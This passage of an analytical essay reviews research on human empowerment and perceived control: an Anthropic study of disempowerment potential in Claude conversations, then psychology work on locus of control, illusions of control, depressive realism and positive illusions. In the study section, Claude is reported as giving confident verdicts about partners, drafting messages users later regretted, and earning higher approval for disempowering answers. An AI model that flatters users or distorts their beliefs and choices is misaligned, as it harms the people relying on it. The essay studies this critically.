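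The definition leaves out how many options a person has. Sharma and colleagues hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. An options theorist would find that hard to accept. Sharma and colleagues present their definition as covering one dimension of empowerment, which they chose partly because they could look for it in single conversations. They leave the narrowing of people's options to later research.

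They also hold that deferring to an assistant doesn't necessarily disempower anyone. Children properly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide for them. Deference is disempowering when it leads to false beliefs, to judgments that aren't really the person's own, or to actions that don't fit the person's values. This is consistent with self-determination theory's account of willing reliance.

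They treat lost skill the same way. A sailor who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing power. Losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her, or to act on that judgment.

Losing the ability to add up long columns leaves the bookkeeper like the sailor, but losing the ability to check a tax return may disempower her by leaving her with false beliefs about her firm. However, the definition concerns what happens to a person, not what she could do. If her assistant never made a mistake and always did as she wished, she would count as fully empowered even if she could do nothing without it. On the competence view, that leaves out how badly off she would be without the assistant.

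The shopkeeper acts on his own values and endorses his plans, so he would pass a test of endorsement alone. He does not meet Sharma and colleagues' definition, which also has a condition about beliefs, because he wrongly believes that his plans are good.

### How often it happens

Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. They compare this to a patient who depends on her doctor for treatment and for understanding her own health. That dependence gives the doctor the potential to disempower her, but whether that happens depends on whether the doctor serves what she considers her best interest.

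They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of the assistant. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds of distortion. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a "mild" rating and a "moderate" one as agreement.

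Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

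The potential for distorted actions was the most common of the three at the milder levels and the least common at the severe level. The rating scheme may explain this. A case counted as severe only if the user handed over many decisions in several areas of life, which is seldom visible in a single conversation, and the researchers could not follow the same person from one conversation to the next.

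About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In the severe cases, users asked for complete messages to a partner, including what hour to send them, and seemed to send them unchanged. When users asked whether a partner was manipulative, Claude sometimes gave a confident verdict instead of helping them work out what they valued. In most of these conversations, users had asked for the verdict or the message. Anthropic describes these users as voluntarily giving up their judgment, with Claude obliging.

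Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and often to have acted on them. In 0.018%, or about 270, users had acted on Claude's guidance in ways that did not seem to fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs of such harm from distorted value judgments. These numbers are probably too low, because a person who regrets a message may never tell the assistant.

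### Approval of disempowering conversations

Users of Claude can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users had apparently acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, which suggests that these users, like the shopkeeper, had not noticed anything wrong.

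People choose which conversations to rate, so the sample is not representative. Sharma and colleagues also could not know how the same users would have rated a different answer to the same question.

The result is worrying because ratings like these help to train assistants, often through a *preference model*, a program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to pick the best. Its picks were about as disempowering as the average answer, so this model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour.

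A user's approval of an answer does not measure how much control she feels. She may approve because the answer was useful, because it flattered her or because it made a painful decision for her, and in the last case she may approve because she feels less in charge. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, and a thumbs up from one of them would not show how much control that person felt. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing people to find out how empowered they feel.

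## How well people judge the control they have

Interviews would show how empowered Claude's users feel, but would show how much control they have only if people judge their own control accurately. In that case, the developers of an assistant could ask users directly and do without the formulas. Otherwise, even honest answers could mislead the developers.

### Questionnaires about life in general

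Rotter's 1966 questionnaire on locus of control has 29 pairs of statements, and respondents pick the statement in each pair that they believe more. Six of the pairs serve only to disguise the questionnaire's purpose. In one of the others, respondents choose between the view that many of the unhappy things in people's lives are partly due to bad luck and the view that misfortunes result from people's own mistakes. A person's score, from 0 to 23, is the number of external answers she picks, meaning those that attribute the outcome to luck or other people.

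Later questionnaires separate beliefs that Rotter had combined. In 1998, Margie Lachman and Suzanne Weaver asked Americans whether they believed they could do what they set their minds to (*mastery*) and, separately, whether they believed obstacles beyond their control got in the way (*constraints*). The bookkeeper might report few constraints, since her assistant can complete everything she starts, but little mastery. A skilled accountant whose firm ignores her advice might report high mastery but many constraints, and a single score could hide the difference between them.

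Scores partly follow people's circumstances. Lachman and Weaver found that people with lower incomes reported less mastery and more constraints. In 1963, Esther Battle and Rotter found that lower-class Black children gave more external answers than middle-class children, Black or white. Poverty and discrimination restrict what people can bring about, so these patterns suggest the answers are partly accurate. They are weak evidence, though, because people who believe they have control may also go on to earn more.

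A better test is whether scores change when circumstances do. Deborah Cobb-Clark and Stefanie Schurer examined this in 2013 with surveys that had followed the same Australians over several years. Working-age adults' scores changed little on average, and the changes showed no clear link with events at work, in the family or in people's health. This stability isn't a flaw for Rotter's purpose, because he wanted to measure an expectation built up over a lifetime. But a score that barely changes when someone loses a job is unlikely to show how a year with an assistant has affected the bookkeeper.

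An external answer can also be correct. Patricia Gurin and her colleagues argued this in 1969, based on a study of students at historically Black colleges in the American South. They separated the students' beliefs about their own lives from their beliefs about why Black people in general did or didn't get ahead. Students who believed in their own control expected to achieve more, as Rotter's theory predicts. But students who blamed discrimination, an external and correct answer, were more likely to aim for jobs that had been closed to Black people and to take part in civil rights protests.

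The same score may also mean different things in different places. In 2013, Cecilia Cheng and colleagues pooled studies from 18 cultural regions and found that the link between an external locus of control and anxiety was weaker in collectivist societies than in individualist ones. An external answer may express reliance on one's family in one country and a feeling of defeat in another. A company with users around the world therefore could not treat a difference between two countries' average scores as a difference in control.

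### Choosing a lottery ticket

In a laboratory, researchers can compare the control people think they have with the control they actually have. Ellen Langer did this in 1975 with games of pure chance and found that people overestimated their influence over the outcome, which she called the *illusion of control*. In one experiment, she sold lottery tickets and later offered to buy them back. People who had picked their own ticket wanted an average of $8.67 for it, while people who had been assigned one at random wanted $1.96, according to *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024). All the tickets had the same chance of winning. In another experiment, people bet more on drawing the higher card when their opponent seemed nervous and awkward than when he seemed confident.

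The price someone asks for a ticket is an indirect measure of how much control they believe they have. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, point out that Langer's tickets carried pictures of football players, letters or symbols, so people may have liked the ones they chose. They may also have expected to feel worse about selling a winning ticket if they had picked it themselves. Either could be true even if they didn't think choosing improved their chances.

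Klusowski and colleagues expected the illusion of control to be robust, but they mostly failed to find it in 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In one experiment, people received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from one to six. They bet an average of 21 cents whether they had chosen the number or received it at random. Making the odds harder to work out, or unknown, made no difference either.

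A lack of difference could mean that the measures were too crude, so the researchers also ran a lottery in which choosing helped. The numbers had chances of winning from 10% to 60%, and people could see which were best. People who chose their number bet 25 cents, and those who didn't bet 20. In the matching lottery, where every number had a 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents. Choosing therefore raised people's bets only when it could improve their chances.

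The illusion did seem to appear when Klusowski and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that their box contained a prize. With three boxes, choosers gave an average of 35.6%, against 32.1% for people with an assigned box. But choice may only have revealed beliefs that people already held. Suppose one person in ten thinks that the middle box has a 60% chance and the others 20% each, while everyone else gives each box a third. If people choose, the believers all take the middle box, and the average estimate for one's own box is

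0.9 × 33.3 + 0.1 × 60 = 36%.

If the experimenter assigns the boxes at random, the believers' estimates for their own box average 33.3%, as do the whole group's. The groups differ by almost 3 points even though choosing has not changed anyone's estimates.

To test this, Klusowski and colleagues asked some people for estimates before anyone had a box. Between a quarter and a third of them already gave unequal odds, even though they had been told the boxes had equal chances. In one experiment, people gave the box they thought most likely an average chance of 39.9% before selection, 38.4% after choosing a box and 39.7% after being assigned one at random. If choosing created an illusion of control, the estimate after choosing should have been the highest.

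Monson and colleagues repeated this test with 3,064 people. About 22% gave unequal odds after choosing, 22% after random assignment and 21% before either had happened. Unequal odds were more common among people with more symptoms of problem gambling and among those who agreed with superstitions such as "horoscopes are right too often for it to be a coincidence". The mistake seems to be about how the world works rather than about one's own power over it.

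These experiments don't rule out every illusion of control. The stakes were a dollar or less, and none of the 17 included Langer's offer to buy tickets back. Klusowski and colleagues also left open whether competition, familiarity or active involvement could produce an illusion of control, even though choice does not.

People also feel more control when they know their choice affects the outcome than when they know it doesn't. In *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction*, Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen (2002) told 63 students that they would proofread medical papers for either 2 or 20 minutes, depending on which of two envelopes came up. Some students picked an envelope knowing that the two contained different times, and others picked one knowing that both contained the same time. For the rest, the experimenter tossed a coin. Students whose choice made a difference reported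 more control than the others. Those whose choice made no difference reported no more control than those who watched the coin toss.

Judging the amount of control seems harder. Langlois and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people placed 24 cards, one at a time, in either of two slots to shorten a spell of unpleasant noise. The experimenters told them, for each card, whether the choice of slot would matter. Depending on the person, it mattered for 0, 6, 12 or 18 of the cards. People with no control felt less in control than everyone else, but people with 6 cards that mattered did not give significantly lower ratings than people with 18. On this evidence, an assistant could take away two thirds of someone's real choices without greatly changing how much control they report.

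### A light that comes on anyway

Unlike a single lottery, Alloy and Abramson's 1979 experiments gave people experience of what their actions did. Students chose on each trial whether to press a button, and at the end they estimated how much control it gave them over a light.

Students generally reported more control when they had more. But those who were not depressed overestimated their control when the button did nothing and the light came on often or they wanted it to come on. They underestimated their control when the button did work but produced something they didn't want.

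A light that comes on often could mislead people into thinking they control it. In *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample*, Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell used 40 trials in which the light came on 30 times, whether or not people pressed the button. Someone who pressed on half the trials could expect to see the light after 15 of her 20 presses. The button would seem to work most of the time, unless she also noticed that the light came on just as often when she didn't press it.

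Another explanation concerns the pauses between trials. Suppose that she treats each pause, when the light is always off, as one more occasion on which she didn't press:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 15 | 5 |
| Did not press | 15 | 5 |
| Pauses between trials | 0 | 40 |

Without the pauses, the contingency is 15/20 − 15/20 = 0. With them, the light came on in only 15 of 60 cases without a press, so the contingency is

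15/20 − 15/60 = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

She would then be reasoning correctly from the wrong set of cases.

People who badly want an outcome judge their control even less accurately, because they act at almost every opportunity and seldom see what happens when they don't. In 1996, Helena Matute exposed people to unpleasant noises that stopped regardless of what they did. People who were trying to stop the noises responded nearly every time and came to think their responses worked. Others, whom she asked to find out how much control they had, held back on many trials and judged their control more accurately.

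An approval button on an assistant could have the same effect. Suppose an assistant sends out invoices whether or not the bookkeeper clicks "approve", and 95% of them are correct. If she always clicks, she sees a correct invoice follow 95% of her clicks, and she can't tell from what she sees that the clicks make no difference. Similarly, in Hew and Bramley's slider experiment, a wider target zone raised people's ratings of control about as much as real influence did.

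People sometimes underestimate their control. In a dissertation on clinically depressed and other patients, Cobbs found that people overestimated their control when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, and that their estimates rose and fell with how often the light came on. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore argued in 2011 that the illusion of control is half of a more general error. In their view, people have only a rough idea of how much control they have, so their estimates stay closer to the middle of the scale than their actual control is. Researchers who study only situations where people have no control will then find only overestimates. For example, if someone's ratings equal 30 plus 0.4 times her true control, both out of 100, a fall in true control from 75 to 25 lowers her rating only from 60 to 40.

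Errors of this kind would distort the size of a change but not its direction. Frequent success is a more serious problem because it can reverse the direction. If an assistant made good results more common but made its user's actions matter less, she could rate her control higher even as it fell.

### Are depressed people more accurate?

The 1979 experiments became famous because depressed students judged their control accurately in all four. Alloy and Abramson had expected them to underestimate it, as the theory of learned helplessness predicted. The idea that depressed people judge their control more accurately than other people do became known as *depressive realism*. If it were true, a cheerful user's report of being in control would deserve less trust than a depressed user's report of having none.

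The evidence that depressed people judge their control more accurately than others is now thin. When Michael Moore and David Fresco pooled the research in 2012, they found an average difference of only −0.07 standard deviations between depressed and other people. Venkatesh and colleagues report that figure and add that both groups overestimated their control, by 0.53 standard deviations among depressed people and 0.60 among the others.

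Venkatesh and colleagues then tested for the effect under conditions likely to produce it. They used a light that came on often, a button that did nothing and pauses of 15 seconds, since earlier research had found the effect with long pauses. One theory was that depressed people brood during the pauses and so don't count them as evidence. The researchers therefore had half the participants dwell on their own feelings beforehand and the rest think about neutral things, such as the layout of a classroom. The 28 clinically depressed people and 39 others overestimated their control to a similar degree, whichever they had thought about. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference between the groups, but large enough to rule out one that would justify trusting one group's judgments more than the other's.

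In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments with larger samples, varying how much control people really had. They tested 248 people recruited online and 134 students (Neuroscience News, *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*). In the online sample, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control *more*, the reverse of the original finding (InsideHook, *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*). Among the students, depression made little difference.

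A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser* replied that the team had redone only the second of the four original experiments, the one with the least robust findings. She also said that depressive realism had always applied only under certain conditions, and that it "simply isn't true" that depressed people perceive the world more accurately in general. In *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments*, the effect appeared only when students had to choose between an option to press and an option not to press. A forum review, *Moderately more than you wanted to know depressive realism*, describes experiments in which the presence of an observer changed which group overestimated its control.

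Even when depressed people estimate their control more accurately than others do, they may not have better judgment. Someone who always gives a low estimate will look accurate whenever they have no control. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* reports that patients were consistently more negative than other people, and that when they seemed more accurate, it was largely because they had applied the wrong rule to less accurate information. To show better judgment, depressed people would have to give high estimates when they have a lot of control as well as low ones when they have none.

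The remaining evidence for depressive realism is that some people in low moods give lower estimates of their control in some versions of the button task. That is no reason to treat the bookkeeper's doubts as more accurate than the shopkeeper's confidence.

### Channel capacity and frustration

The laboratory tasks measure actual control by contingency. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), in *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, instead used empowerment, calculated as channel capacity, and compared it with what people reported while steering.

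Twelve people played a mobile phone game in which they tried to keep a car on a road that moved unpredictably from side to side. They could choose left, right or neutral, and a beep sounded whenever the car left the road. Each person played three versions for two minutes each. In one, the car followed their actions exactly. In another, random jolts also moved it. The third had both the jolts and a delay of about a third of a second. The screen showed the car only as a dot hidden in a cloud of dots, which grew wider with the delay.

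Trendafilov and Murray-Smith calculated the empowerment of each version in advance. Three fully reliable actions give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The table gives their other two figures, converted to bits, and the number of players who liked each version most and least.

| Version | Empowerment | Liked most | Liked least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.58 bits | 9 | 1 |
| Jolts | 0.49 bits | 3 | 4 |
| Jolts and delay | 0.06 bits | 0 | 7 |

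As empowerment fell, average frustration rose, people spent more time off the road and were less certain where the car was, and they rated their own performance lower. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) cite this in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* as evidence that people associate low empowerment with frustration.

The match between perceived and objective control is looser than the averages suggest. Adding the delay removed most of the remaining empowerment, but people performed about as well as they did with the jolts alone and rated their performance about the same. In response to the loss of control, four players moved their fingers nearly 20% less, three moved them at least 20% more, and five hardly changed. Most of those five disliked the version with jolts more than the one with almost no empowerment, perhaps because its display was more erratic.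 Trendafilov and Murray-Smith acknowledge that the results varied a good deal from person to person.

The study also doesn't show that people were responding to channel capacity. Jolts and delays are irritating in themselves, and they make people fail more often, which is frustrating whatever the cause. All three versions offered the same three actions, so the study can't show how people feel when empowerment rises because they have more options, as it does for the bookkeeper. The questionnaires covered frustration, effort and uncertainty, not how much control people thought they had.

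To test whether people respond to the failure rate or to capacity, an experiment could have them try the light switch that works 90% of the time, both with and without a lamp that flashes red at each failure. The switch fails equally often either way, but its capacity is higher with the lamp. If people found both versions equally frustrating, their frustration would depend on the failure rate. If they preferred the version with the lamp, capacity might explain why, though they might also just like being told when the switch fails.

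### How to find out whether reports can be trusted

The same idea applies to ratings of control, which should depend on how much influence people actually have, not on how often things go well. An experimenter can vary the two independently. The percentages here are the chances that a light comes on, and the overall figures assume that people press on half of the trials.

| | Light on 25% of the time overall | Light on 75% of the time overall |
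|---|---|---|
| Contingency of 0 | 25% with a press, 25% without | 75% with a press, 75% without |
| Contingency of 0.5 | 50% with a press, 0% without | 100% with a press, 50% without |

Someone who judges control accurately would give the same ratings across each row and higher ratings in the bottom row, while someone who goes by success would give higher ratings in the right-hand column. Existing experiments cover parts of this design, but most collect only one judgment from each person. If each person judged many buttons, researchers could estimate how much that person's ratings depend on contingency and how much on success. If ratings depended strongly on contingency and only weakly on success, they could stand in for objective control, at least in tasks this simple.

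Practice and incentives might improve people's ratings of their control, but perhaps not for long. In *Depressed and Nondepressed Students*, Tang offered money for accurate judgments. Non-depressed students became more accurate immediately afterwards but overestimated their control again on later tasks. Teaching people to leave the button alone now and then might have a longer-lasting effect, since they would see what happens when they don't press it.

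For someone who works with an assistant, working without it is the equivalent of leaving the button alone. A firm could ask its staff which results they expect to achieve with and without the assistant, then withdraw it for a few days and compare their predictions with their results. The bookkeeper would be accurate if she said 16 and 2, even if she was unhappy about it. The shopkeeper would have to predict how often his plans will succeed with and without the assistant's praise. If predictions like these usually proved right, developers could rely on asking people. If people were right about work with the assistant but wrong about work without it, developers who relied on questionnaires would miss the loss of skill that the competence view is about.

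## Whether a mistaken sense of control does people good

The shopkeeper would say on a questionnaire that he is in control. He would be mistaken, but the mistake may still do him some good. He is cheerful and keeps working, and he might have stopped trying if he had known that half his plans would fail.

### Positive illusions

Taylor and Brown (1988) argued in *Illusion and Well-Being* that most mentally healthy people hold three *positive illusions*: too flattering a view of themselves, an exaggerated belief in their control over events, and too much optimism about the future. They claimed these illusions help people be happy, care about others and work productively. They were disputing psychologists' belief, for much of the twentieth century, that an accurate view of oneself and the world was a mark of mental health.

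An illusion in this sense is a lasting tendency to err in one direction. Taylor and Brown's evidence for the illusion of control came mainly from Langer's gambling experiments and from tasks like Alloy and Abramson's button, and the gambling evidence looks weaker now than it did in 1988. Klusowski and colleagues mostly failed to find the illusion when people chose their own lottery numbers. In *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock, 2023), some students chose among options that they knew would all lead to the same result. Their average rating of their own control ranged from 3 to 26 out of 100, depending on the number of options and when they answered. The students overestimated their control, but the ratings were low enough that few of them can have felt powerful.

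Taylor and Brown acknowledged that most of the evidence for the benefits was correlational. Happy people report more control, but happiness may make people feel in control. One of the few experiments they cited was by McFarland and Ross (1982), who led some people to credit themselves for a success and blame the task for a failure. These people were in a better mood afterwards than people led to the opposite explanations. This shows that a flattering explanation can lift someone's mood for a while, but not that it improves their mental health.

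An exaggerated belief in control may partly come true, because people who expect to succeed try harder and for longer. Taylor and Brown thought that illusions would lead to success more often than giving up would, even when the odds were poor.

Whether a mistaken sense of control does someone good depends on how the cost of trying compares with the likely gain. Suppose a freelancer has a 10% chance of winning any contract she bids for but believes the chance is 40%, and each bid takes £100 worth of her time. If a contract is worth £1,500, a bid brings in £150 on average, so she would have bid even if she had known the true odds. If a contract is worth only £500, a bid brings in £50 on average, but she bids because she expects £200. If she weighs costs correctly, the illusion therefore adds only bids that lose money on average. It can help her if fear would otherwise stop her from making worthwhile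 bids, or if confidence makes her bids better.

Taylor and Brown left open whether illusions make people persist at hopeless tasks. In some experiments, people with high self-esteem had persisted more than others, but in other experiments they were the quickest to stop when they had the chance.

### The dispute over the evidence

Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, examined the logic and the evidence and concluded that the benefit "remains unproven". They questioned whether depressed people see things more accurately, and whether students at elite universities are under an illusion when they think themselves better than most people.

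Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, replied that students also rate themselves above other students at their own university. They added that their argument did not depend on depressed people being accurate, because if most healthy people have illusions, accuracy cannot be essential to health. This is fair, but it doesn't show that illusions make anyone healthier. In a one-page rejoinder, Block and Colvin (1994) wrote that the two interpretations could not be reconciled and urged readers to judge for themselves.

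Part of the trouble is arithmetic. Researchers often measure an illusion as the difference between what someone believes and what is true. Suppose that four people rate their control out of 10, and that their well-being depends only on what they believe:

| | Believed control | Actual control | Overestimate | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | +4 | 8 |
| Cleo | 4 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
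| Dan | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Ben gets no benefit from overestimating his control that Ada doesn't get from her accurate belief. Even so, the correlation between overestimating and well-being is 0.71, so a researcher could report that illusions are associated with happiness.

Sarah Humberg and colleagues separated these possibilities in 2019, using tests of reasoning and vocabulary. Most of their measures of adjustment depended on how highly people rated their own ability, and they found only limited evidence that overrating it brought any further benefit. They also found little support for the idea that accurate self-knowledge or a slight overestimate is best. In the same year, Michael Dufner and colleagues pooled 299 samples, with about 127,000 people, and found that those with inflated views of themselves were more satisfied with life and less depressed. Inflated views also predicted later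 well-being. Self-enhancers made a better impression than others on strangers, but not on people who had known them for longer.

The pooled result is good evidence that people who think well of themselves tend to feel well. It is much weaker evidence about control, since most of these studies measured people's general opinion of themselves. According to the blog Replication Index, most studies of the benefits also rely on people's own ratings of their well-being. Someone who rates his abilities generously may rate his happiness generously too.

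Taylor and Brown's reply also narrowed the original claim. They said that the illusion of control is typically a mild exaggeration of control people do have, and that they had never meant to recommend believing in control where there is none. Otherwise, they wrote, someone who believes she makes the sun rise would be a model of mental health. This leaves three claims to test: that belief in control helps people who have control, that it helps people who don't, and that it does no harm when people later find out they were wrong.

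### When the control is real

The best-known evidence comes from a Connecticut nursing home, where Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that residents were declining partly because they had so little to decide. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they describe giving residents on one floor a talk about their responsibility for themselves. *Flipping Patients and Frames* reports that these residents could choose, for example, how to arrange their furniture. Each also had a plant to look after. On another floor, the talk stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. They also got plants, but nurses watered them.

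Three weeks later, nurses judged that 93% of the first group had improved, while 71% of the second had become more debilitated. Staff ratings of the residents' happiness rose on average from 6.31 to 6.65 in the first group and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 in the second, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. These ratings covered only 45 people, about half of the residents.

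Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months and reported in 1977 that the first group was still doing better and that fewer of its members had died. A year later they published a correction, which drew far less attention. They had miscalculated the test statistic for deaths. The correct value was about 1.74, not 3.14, which put it below the usual threshold for significance, and they called for "a more cautious interpretation".

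Christopher Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, went back to the raw counts:

| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Given responsibility | 7 | 40 |
| Comparison floor | 13 | 31 |

The death rates are 15% and 30%. His own test, which is more usual for such counts, did not reach significance either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of the comparison floor to 32 in favour of the other, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit or none. If three of the deaths on the comparison floor had occurred on the other floor, each floor would have had ten. Mike Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, which goes too far, because a study this small could easily miss one. To detect a fall from 30% to 15% four times out of five, researchers would need about 120 residents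 in each group.

Langer and Rodin randomly assigned floors, not individual residents, and had only one floor in each condition. The effect of the talk therefore can't be separated from the effect of the floor. As Hall points out, one floor may have had fitter residents, more sunlight or more diligent staff. Adding more residents on the same two floors would not have solved this problem. The comparison group also wasn't neutral, because its residents were told that others would look after them. That talk may have harmed them as much as the other talk helped its audience.

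Later nursing-home studies were smaller still. Banziger and Roush gave some residents responsibility for a bird feeder. World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* lists 40 participants in three groups. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared two groups of 14. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect to expect from a talk and a few choices. Small studies that find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it.

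Scholars have been less cautious about the plant study than its correction called for. The psychologist James Coyne counted 848 citations of the study and six of the correction, according to the McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*

Giving residents real choices probably made them more active and somewhat happier, but the effect on how long they lived is unknown. The studies are also poor evidence that a mistaken sense of control does people good, because the residents who felt responsible had real decisions to make and a plant that would die if they neglected it.

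### Control that people do not want

Even real control is sometimes unwelcome. In a 1989 review, Jerry Burger described three situations in which people react badly to having more of it. They may worry about how they will look if they choose badly, expect a worse result than if someone more capable were in charge, or dwell on an unpleasant event because control makes it more predictable. A nervous patient who could take her own blood sample might leave it to the nurse for all three reasons.

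Taylor and Brown suggested that people keep "acknowledged pockets of incompetence", such as money or dancing, and leave these to others. People may even exaggerate how bad they are at such things, which gives them an excuse not to try. Taylor and Brown knew of no research on this. If they are right, the bookkeeper might come to use her low opinion of her own ability as a reason for leaving everything to the assistant.

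Burger's review makes it harder to treat more control as good in itself. An assistant that hands back a decision may help a person who wants to make it but burden one who thinks the assistant would decide better. The second reason in his list, though, applies only if the assistant would in fact decide better.

### When the control is not real

In 1970, James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel tested the effect of a false sense of control. They gave 40 men a series of six-second electric shocks and had them press a switch as each began. They then told half the men that reacting quickly would shorten the next shocks, but everyone's next shocks lasted three seconds, however fast they reacted. The men who believed they had shortened their shocks showed less arousal than the others, as measured by how well their skin conducted electricity, which increases with sweating.

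Here the belief was false and the events were the same, so the belief itself must have calmed them. Taylor and Brown cite later hospital experiments in which patients who believed they had some control coped better with stressful procedures, even when that control was largely perceived rather than real. Taylor et al. (2003) go further and claim that falsely positive views of one's illness and of one's power to influence it promote health and longer life.

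The evidence for the stronger claim is mostly correlational. Taylor and Brown describe a study in which men who had HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than men who didn't have the virus. Among the infected men, the optimists felt more in control and took better care of their health. But men who took better care of their health had some reason for optimism and some real influence over their condition. The study therefore fits the first claim at least as well as the stronger one.

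In all these cases, believers had little to lose by being wrong. Geer's men had no better option than to press the switch. People whose work rewards accuracy have more to lose. Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2003) studied 107 traders at investment banks in the City of London. The traders watched an index move on a screen and pressed keys that they had been told might affect it, but the keys did nothing. Traders who believed more strongly that they had influenced the index earned less and received lower ratings from their managers.

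The study doesn't show that the illusion caused the poorer performance. People who are slow to learn from feedback might both misjudge the keys and trade badly. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that illusions of control generally help people work productively. The review *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism* similarly concludes that wild optimism has considerable psychological costs.

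The benefits and harms may also come at different times. Taylor (1995) reports experiments in which people weighing up a decision saw themselves less favourably and their risks as greater than people planning how to carry one out. So people may be fairly realistic when they set goals and more optimistic once they start work. That would be sensible, because doubt is useful while a plan can still change. The shopkeeper's assistant disrupts this pattern by praising his plan while he should still be doubting it.

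No experiment described here settles whether a false belief in control does people good overall. One that could would have to vary what people believe separately from what they can do:

| | Told that the button works | Told that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Button works** | True belief in control | Control that people overlook |
| **Button does nothing** | False belief in control | True belief that they lack control |

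The button might shorten bursts of loud noise, and people in the bottom row would hear the same bursts as people in the top row, whatever they pressed. The second claim depends on the bottom row alone. If people with the false belief were calmer than people who knew the truth, the belief would have helped them. To measure its harm, the experimenter could offer everyone a working button for a small fee. People who wrongly thought they already had one would probably not pay, and would sit through noise they could have cut short. The experimenter would have to measure how much noise people heard as well as how they felt. Around 175 people in each cell would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations four times out of five.

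### When people find out

Richard Schulz's work in a retirement home is often taken as a warning about what happens next. In a study he published in 1976, college students visited elderly residents over about two months. Ten residents chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Another ten had no choice but knew when to expect their visitor, ten were visited without warning, and ten had no visits. The first two groups did about equally well, and better than the other two.

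Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study ended. The residents who had benefited had declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the others had stayed much the same.

However, the residents who decided on visits were right to think they had control, and they lost it along with their visitors. The residents who had only known when to expect a visit declined too, so the loss of control cannot be the whole explanation. With ten people in each group, a few illnesses could also have changed the pattern. In Connecticut, residents could keep making decisions and watering their plants after the researchers left, which may be why their improvement seemed to last.

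For the bookkeeper, the warning is fairly direct, because losing the assistant would leave her able to do less than before she had it.

There is less evidence about beliefs that prove false. Taylor and Brown report that patients with advancing illness tend to shift their sense of control from curing the disease to managing symptoms and daily life, and that those who feel in control of these cope better. This suggests people can cope with losing one false belief if there is still something they can really influence. They may also not give up the belief for long. Taylor and Brown describe a "cognitive drift", in which bad news sharply changes someone's opinion of himself and the old opinion then returns. After a poor season, the shopkeeper might revise his plans for a month and then go back to trusting the praise.

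Researchers could test this in the noise experiment by telling half of the people who wrongly believed their button worked that it never had, then giving everyone a new task with a working button. If the people who learned the truth tried less than people who never held the belief, the illusion would have done harm that continued after it was corrected.

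## Whether more options make people feel more in control

The residents in Connecticut had only a few decisions to make, such as how to arrange their furniture, whereas an assistant can show its user dozens of suppliers, plans or drafts at once. Channel-capacity empowerment rises with every extra option the user can reliably pick, from 3 bits for 8 options to 6 bits for 64. But a user may feel less able to choose from 64 options than from 8. Psychologists call it *choice overload* when a longer list leaves people less satisfied, or less willing to choose at all.

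### Jams, essays and chocolates

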